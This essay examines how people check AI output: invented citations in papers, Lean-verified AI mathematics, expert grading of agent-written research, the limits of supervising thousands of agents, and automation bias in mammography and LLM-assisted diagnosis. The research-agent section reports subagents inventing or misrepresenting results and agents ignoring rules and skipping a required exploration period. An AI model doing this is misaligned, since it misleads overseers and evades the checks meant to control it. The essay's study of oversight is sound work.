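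Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fake citations at the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Other papers already cite some of the invented references, and some appear in systematic reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question and inform treatment guidelines. A doctor who follows such a guideline is several steps removed from anyone who could have noticed that the references were fake.

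Reviewers at AI conferences also miss invented references. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its staff confirmed that 100 references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned, were probably invented. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analyses the data, reports that three to five reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identifies about 300 papers with invented references at conferences on computational linguistics. These figures can't be used to calculate how often reviewers catch invented references, because nobody counted the submissions in which a reviewer spotted one.

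Journal editors can make the same mistake as authors. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that an editorial co-written by the editors of a higher-education journal had 31 references, at least nine of which were wrong or did not exist.

### What journals and conferences ask for

Authors are formally responsible for checking their papers. Since 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has asked authors to disclose their use of AI and held them responsible for everything they submit. A commentary published alongside the *Lancet* letter states that this includes the references. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape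 clinical guidelines*.

Reviewers have a lighter duty. NeurIPS tells them to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Reviewers often disagree even on the core arguments. In 2014 and 2021, two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of them. Checking references had never been a standard part of the job. About a quarter of references in medical journals contain an error, so a reviewer who can't find a cited paper may reasonably suspect a typing mistake.

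Topaz and his colleagues want publishers to check references with software before peer review begins. This is a sensible division of work, because checking whether a paper exists is mechanical and reviewers have little time. The software would not catch a real paper that fails to support the claim it is cited for, so someone still has to read the cited papers, as with legal precedents.

### What Lean checks in a mathematical proof

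Mathematicians can hand over much more of the checking to software. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. Authors can mark a gap with the keyword "sorry" while they work, but a finished proof must pass without it and without extra axioms. The program checks the steps of the argument far more reliably than a tired referee would, and it takes almost none of the referee's time.

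On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts include claimed solutions to several famous open problems. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

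The warning proved justified within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised fourteen more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. The withdrawal rate is low, but it reflects only the errors readers had found by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

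Finding the rest will take people a long time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a specialist in Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Some manuscripts are barely readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin". She then asked ChatGPT, which called at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. That is weak evidence against the result, since ChatGPT had also said the invented cases in *Mata* were real.

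Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Readers would then have had much less to check, though even a proof that Lean accepts needs some checking.

### What Lean leaves to people

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody defined "prime" in Lean to include every positive whole number, Lean would accept a trivial proof of the statement, but that proof wouldn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. The definitions in research mathematics are longer and build on one another, so mistakes like this are harder to spot. But checking a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

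The written paper also needs its own check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen demonstrated this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). The theorem was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² (at *x* = 0 this gives −1 instead of 1), and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted it, and a user who saw only that result could have concluded that the original proof was sound.

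Bastounis and his colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, the subject of one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. At one point the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so the Lean result is weaker. At another point both the bound and the argument for it differ. They argue that the written proof needs ordinary peer review because Lean has not checked it, though they do not claim that it is wrong.

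They also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Because that result concerns all possible texts, it doesn't prevent a specialist from comparing one paper with its code, though this is a large job for a proof of this length.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and they would be learning from the version nobody has checked. Buzzard told a Royal Society meeting in October that AI companies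 are doing only one part of the job.

Lean also does not check who had an idea first. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said that none of the problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. This is an omission error, and noticing it required knowledge of the literature.

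OpenAI handled a later claim differently. In late October, it said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This avoids another flood of unchecked papers, but it relies on five readers to find errors, when hundreds of specialists might look for them if the proof were public.

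### Judging an agent's research

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, so experts have to judge its quality. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents under unusually good conditions for such judgement. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table has shifted away from the kind a prediction model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and graphics processors for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

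The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People only patched a software bug, granted a 24-hour extension and asked for a more readable draft. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on shifted data 1 out of 6.

The second agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found the experimental choices bizarre and the set of personality traits apparently hand-picked. Both agents started with hypotheses the authors considered reasonable, then dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. A reader new to the topic could easily have taken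 the outcome for a careful negative result, since the papers were cautiously worded and came with code to reproduce every number.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents' own AI-written reviews contained many of the experts' criticisms, including the hand-picked traits. But the reviews mixed the fatal flaws with many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports. A supervisor who read those reports would have found most of the problems mentioned but would not have learned which ones were fatal.

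Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The researchers published their materials so that others can check their judgement, except for the agent's paper and detailed logs on the question that was still unpublished. When they repeated the question about shifted data with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same failures recurred, though the new agent did find realistic data. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

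The graders could see these flaws because they had spent months on the same questions. Researchers who delegate a question to an agent usually hope to avoid that work, so they will know less about the question when they get the answer.

### Supervising thousands of agents

AI companies now delegate research on a much larger scale. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, with about 30,000 agents running at once on one platform. It based the 26% figure on ratings by its own models. Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure how much work Claude directs, not how closely anyone checks it or how many errors the supervisors catch.

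If 30,000 agents each produced one result a day, and a person needed twenty minutes to check each result, the checking would take 10,000 hours a day, or 1,250 people working eight hours each. Agents can work much faster than this, and twenty minutes would not have been enough to find the flaws that Africa and Nguyen described. At this volume, people cannot meaningfully approve every result. They can set goals and permissions, read summaries and examine a sample, which puts them on the loop for most of the work.

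Sampling is better at revealing that a problem exists than at removing it. If 300 of the 30,000 results were flawed, a random sample of 100 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one. Nearly all the other flawed results would remain unless the first discovery led someone to look for them.

Anthropic has already run into this limit in its software, where human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole can get. If review originally took a fifth of the total time, for instance, even instant coding could make the process at most five times faster. Any further gain has to come from reviewing less, reviewing faster or giving the review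 to another AI.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gives mixed evidence on AI review. In five cases, a subagent assigned part of the work by the main agent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents and caught all five. The AI reviewers also never accepted either agent's paper in their main self-review. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected every paper, including good ones, would have produced the same record.

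Written instructions did not control the agents well. Both agents acknowledged rules about how to spend their time but later ignored them, and both exceeded the page limit. The researchers tried to enforce one rule with software that stopped an agent from writing until it had explored the question for 48 hours, but a subagent could waive the wait if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

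## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

Breast-screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have regular mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, so that doctors can find cancers early. Few of these women have cancer. In southwest Sweden, radiologists working without AI find it in about five of every 1,000 women screened. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, describes the work as repetitive, with radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. The work resembles the tasks in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge drew on.

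European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. A pooled analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) found that double reading detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is a small gain for nearly twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Two readers also miss some visible cancers. When researchers re-examined the last mammograms of women whose cancer was found between screenings, about 20% to 30% showed highly suspicious signs.

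### Prompt, reader or sorter

A screening programme can use AI to mark suspicious areas on the image for the radiologist. It can also use AI as a reader that makes its own assessment, either in place of one radiologist or in addition to both. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence their first judgement. Any image that the AI scored above a set risk threshold then went to the consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

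When AI is used to sort mammograms, it scores each one, and the score determines how much human attention the mammogram gets. The sorting usually happens before anyone reads the mammogram, but *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that sorted women after radiologists had cleared their mammograms. The trial invited women whose AI scores were in the top 6.9% and gave a randomly chosen group of them an MRI scan.

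American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks possible tumours, before large studies had measured its effect in practice. Fenton and colleagues (2007) and Lehman and colleagues (2015) then found no gain in accuracy. Lång and colleagues report that Fenton's team saw a 34% rise in the detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. The rise could have been chance, and detection of invasive cancers did not increase. Radiologists had to dismiss CAD's false marks, and the software also produced more false positives, meaning recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer. Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

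### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Modern AI is more accurate than CAD, which makes it more tempting to follow. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, which runs from normal to highly suspicious. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 suggestions wrong.

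Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, includes the experiment among its main evidence of harm. These are the shares of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

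More experienced radiologists did better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the best group was right less than half the time. When the suggestion was right, the groups performed almost the same. A hospital that judged its radiologists only on those cases could not have told which of them could work without the AI.

Wrong reassurance from AI may also change where radiologists look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which median sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader detects, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Radiologists also looked at these cases less often and for less time. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of automation bias. Adding more prompts was not a simple solution, because cases with four or more took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with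 none.

Results from other experiments differ on how well experience protects people from AI errors. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of fictional breast cases. A misleading AI risk estimate cut the share of correct management decisions from 77.3% to 45.3% among early-stage trainees, while advanced trainees stayed at about 90%. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for bulging arteries. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3%, while the very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

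Both studies were small, and the trainees read text rather than images. The type of error may also matter. A false alarm on a scan shows an expert where to look, and they can then recognise a harmless variation. When the AI marks nothing, a reader has to search the whole image to check it.

### Why the figures do not carry over to a clinic

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI's suggestions were wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases, far more often than anyone would accept from a working product. If the very experienced radiologists stayed as accurate as they were when the AI was right and when it was wrong, they would rate about 71% of images correctly with that AI, but about 82% with one that was wrong 2% of the time. The radiologists never rated the images without suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better alone. They also couldn't consult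 a colleague, and their mistakes couldn't lead to a real patient's cancer being missed.

Reader studies can also include a higher proportion of cancers than screening does. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set in which half the mammograms came from women with cancer, partly to examine how such a high proportion affects readers. Radiologists who expect cancer in half the images will read them differently than they would in screening, where they expect it in one of every 200.

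These findings don't show that automation bias is weaker in clinics, because radiologists may catch a smaller share of the AI's errors when errors are rarer. Reader studies can't settle this, since they have to include many errors to measure how people respond to them.

### How pathologists weigh an AI's estimate

The pathologists whom Rosbach and colleagues tested did better on average with AI, but sometimes gave up a correct answer for its wrong one. Both results can follow from the same habit. Psychologists measure how far a person moves towards advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

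weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The influence of AI advice on a pathologist's estimate can be expressed as a weight, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. A pathologist who first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then changes the estimate to 50% after seeing the AI's figure of 60%, has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the pathologist's own first estimate.

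Giving advice about half the weight is reasonable if the adviser is as accurate as the person deciding and judges independently, because the errors in the two estimates partly cancel out. But a pathologist who moves halfway towards every suggestion also moves halfway towards the bad ones. Supervision requires telling good suggestions from bad ones, which a pathologist may be unable to do even with a good average score.

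The average gain can still be large. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it, and the median diagnosis took 18.3% less time with AI. The accuracy gain is net of any correct diagnoses the pathologists abandoned on the AI's advice. However, the system's developers ran the study, and they measured the gain in a test rather than in routine care.

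### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence from routine care is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

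The AI also marked suspicious areas, but only on images that scored 8 or more, to limit distractions. As Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, the software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only after reading the image without them. They were also told to recall women with scores in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and the consensus meetings continued as before.

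However, the radiologists in MASAI could see the overall risk score from the start. The researchers wanted this to create a "beneficial bias", in which a low score would make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women and a high score would make them less inclined to dismiss a cancer. In ScreenTrustCAD, by contrast, the researchers hid the AI's verdict to keep the radiologists' judgement independent.

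The table combines results from Hernström and colleagues with the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
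| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers than those doing standard double reading, with 44.2% fewer readings, and recalled only seven more women who did not have cancer. The AI group found one cancer for every 181 readings, compared with one for every 419 under double reading.

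### Cancers found between screenings

Finding more cancers can lead to unnecessary treatment, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to consider the AI arrangement no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result met that standard, but it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. AuntMinnie's headline, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, is misleading because an interval cancer is one that screening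 failed to find.

The rates correspond to about 11 fewer interval cancers in the AI group (82, against 93 in the other), while radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from the extra cancers detected, and it is uncertain how much the women who had them benefited. Encouragingly, the AI group had 58 more invasive tumours of 20 millimetres or less, which are easier to treat, and no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers. Some of the extra tumours would probably have been found at a later screening, at a more advanced stage. But as Sánchez points out, none of the trial's reports measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

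The trial covered one regional programme, one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Its 16 radiologists were mostly very experienced, and they knew which group each woman was in. In the programme's standard double reading, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment and may rely on it, as the later reviewers of the Chicago brief relied on the drafter. A programme with two fully independent readers might gain less from AI.

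### Results from other programmes

MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results in early 2026, according to AuntMinnie. Several programmes have compared screening with and without AI without randomising. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper from July 2026, cites one such study in which detection rose by 17%, false positives fell by 32% and the reading workload fell by 34%. In another, detection rose by 18%. These results are in the same direction as MASAI's, but the women or the radiologists in the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the outcome. The panel considers that MASAI confirms a role for AI-supported reading in future screening.

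The gains vary with how programmes use AI. Hernström and colleagues compare their results with two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which AI worked alongside a single radiologist. Detection in those studies was only 4% to 5% higher than with two radiologists and no AI. In a Spanish study, two radiologists both had AI support, and detection on standard mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women. But recalls also rose, from 6.2% to 6.6%, and the number of readings did not fall. The products and the women screened differed between these studies, so how each programme used AI may explain only part of the variation.

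### How bias and benefit can coexist

The interim results of MASAI show how unevenly the cancers were spread across the risk scores. Lång and colleagues give the figures for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per image | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
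| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Under standard double reading, a second radiologist would have spent most of the time on images from the top row. MASAI dropped the second reading for those images and kept it for the images that scored 10, which contained 85% of the cancers found. Automation bias is probably strongest for low scores, because radiologists almost never see one turn out to be wrong. But it can do the least damage there, because so few of those women have cancer. The count of six could be too low if low scores made the radiologists careless. In that case, some of the missed cancers should have appeared later as interval cancers, but the final results showed no sign of an increase in those.

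High scores require the opposite skill. Thirteen out of 14 women with a score of 10 had no cancer that the radiologists could find, so anyone who works with the system soon learns to treat a high score as a reason to look carefully, not as a diagnosis. Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, taught their participants to trust the AI by starting with ten correct suggestions. Radiologists had instructions to recall the 490 women in the top 1% unless the alarm was obviously false, yet they recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. They dismissed 301 of the 354 alarms that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, or 85%. A few of those 301 women may have had a cancer that surfaced later, but the radiologists were clearly not approving every AI suggestion.

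The two kinds of study also measure different things. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the AI is wrong, which is close to the catch rate in the residual-error formula. MASAI compared the final results of two complete ways of working. Some radiologists in MASAI may well have missed cancers because of a low score, while the AI helped them find a larger number they would otherwise have overlooked. Because the trial tested the risk scores, the hidden marks and the second reading together, it cannot show which mattered most. A hospital that buys the same software but shows the marks immediately, or lets new radiologists read alone, is not using the arrangement MASAI tested.

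The trial also does not show how radiologists will behave after ten years with AI. The increase in detection grew from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the system better and to trust it more as they heard what happened to the women they recalled. But this feedback is uneven, because radiologists soon learn when a high score led them to a cancer, while a cancer that the AI scored low may take two years to appear, and they may never hear of it. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance, and they recommend that programmes monitor how the AI performs after adopting it. Radiologists who always read with AI may also lose some of their unaided skill.

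## Doctors' diagnoses with advice from language models

The software in the MASAI trial gave radiologists a score and, on some images, a few marks, whereas a language model can write out possible diagnoses for almost any patient a doctor describes, give arguments for and against each one and suggest which tests to order. Sánchez raises the concern that fluent, assured writing makes automation bias more likely, because it can convey more confidence than the answer deserves, but found no study that tested this directly.

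Researchers have mostly studied these models with vignettes, which are written summaries of a patient's symptoms, history, examination and first test results. Doctors read the vignette and write down their diagnoses, and other doctors grade the answers without knowing what help each doctor had. Because the researchers know the correct diagnosis, they can tell good advice from bad, which is often impossible in a clinic at the time. But the vignette's writer has already selected the facts, and collecting them is a large part of a doctor's work.

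### Doctors who scored below the model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six case vignettes, randomly assigning them to use either GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or the usual sources alone. Graders awarded points for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. According to a later overview, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Access to the model didn't clearly save time either. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it, though the confidence interval was wide (2 to 30 points).

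The physicians with GPT-4 would probably have done better by copying its answers, so too much trust is unlikely to have been their main problem. Some may have overruled good advice. Others may not have received good advice because, as Goh and colleagues suggested, they lacked practice in writing prompts. The physicians were supervising a system that did the job better than they did, at least on written cases, which Bainbridge considered an impossible task. Companies have since replaced GPT-4 with stronger models.

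### First opinion or second opinion

Several of the same researchers then tested whether a better-designed tool would help. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a doctor. The doctor and the model each analysed the case. The model then set out where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited the doctor to discuss it. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the model's analysis before giving their own (AI as first opinion). The other 43 answered first, then saw the model's analysis and could revise their answers (AI as second opinion).

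Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% with AI as a second opinion and 85% with AI as a first opinion. The vignettes and scoring scheme were the same as in the trial by Goh and colleagues, and the doctors without AI scored about the same in both trials, so the new design probably explains much of the improvement. But the AI alone averaged 87%, and neither group of doctors with AI clearly beat it. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a trial on treatment decisions, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer and did no better than GPT-4 alone.

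The 3-point gap between the first-opinion and second-opinion groups could be chance. But the first-opinion group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts of the answer a doctor would act on. One would expect this if seeing the AI's answer early pulls doctors closer to it and the AI is usually right. The average score would then rise even if the doctors had become worse at spotting the AI's mistakes.

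The second-opinion arrangement has the advantage of recording what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's analysis. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the analysis and fell in 12 (about 8%). The pathologists tested by Rosbach and colleagues abandoned a correct answer in a similar share of cases, 7%, though the two measures are not identical.

The model's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. In a random sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI gave its list first and 48% of the time when it had already received the doctor's answer. The instructions called for independent analysis, but the model apparently anchored on the doctor's answer. A doctor could easily take that agreement as confirmation, and 97% of the second-opinion group said the AI's recommendations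 had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Programmers could fix this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

### Errors planted in the advice

Neither Goh's team nor Everett's altered the AI's answers, so their trials give little evidence of how well doctors catch its errors. Ihsan Qazi, of the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues measured this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, whenever they wished. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half,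 the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

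These averages cover all six vignettes, but both groups had the same good advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The drop was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

These physicians had twenty hours of training, far more than most employers will offer, and still showed automation bias. The training may have reduced the bias, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. The result is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias.

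The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone. Another experiment suggests that wrong advice can make them do worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. The review adds that people defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to verify.

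Clinicians can accept a recommendation even when they doubt it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations on average but accepted half of them. The paper suggests that people may accept a recommendation because it looks plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. If so, asking staff how much they trust a tool will not show how they use it.

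### A traffic light on the advice

If doctors can't tell which answers to distrust, software might be able to flag them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six vignettes. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a coloured light for each case.

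According to the trial's registration, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva under the same title, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the light's colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, on a test where ChatGPT scored 85%, an average confidence of 80% would give a red light and 95% an orange one. Green lights also came with a standard warning.

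Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or almost as large as the loss in the first trial. They saw both cues together, so it is unclear whether the light, the reminder or the combination helped.

The light may also work less well on a model's real mistakes. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations themselves, and a competent model has a fair chance of detecting an error that someone else inserted. When ChatGPT reaches a wrong diagnosis by itself, GPT-5.1 may well be confident in it, since GPT-5.1 gave the advice. The other two models could make the same mistake if they were trained on similar texts. A doctor who relies on the light would then have a second reason to accept the wrong answer. Testing the light on mistakes the model actually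 made would show how much of the benefit remains.

### Why explanations do not protect doctors

Bokov and colleagues summarise a 2023 randomised vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Such explanations typically highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the software. Clinicians could use the highlighting to judge the advice for themselves, but to recognise that it is in the wrong place they have to know roughly where it should be, and a clinician who knows that has less need of the advice.

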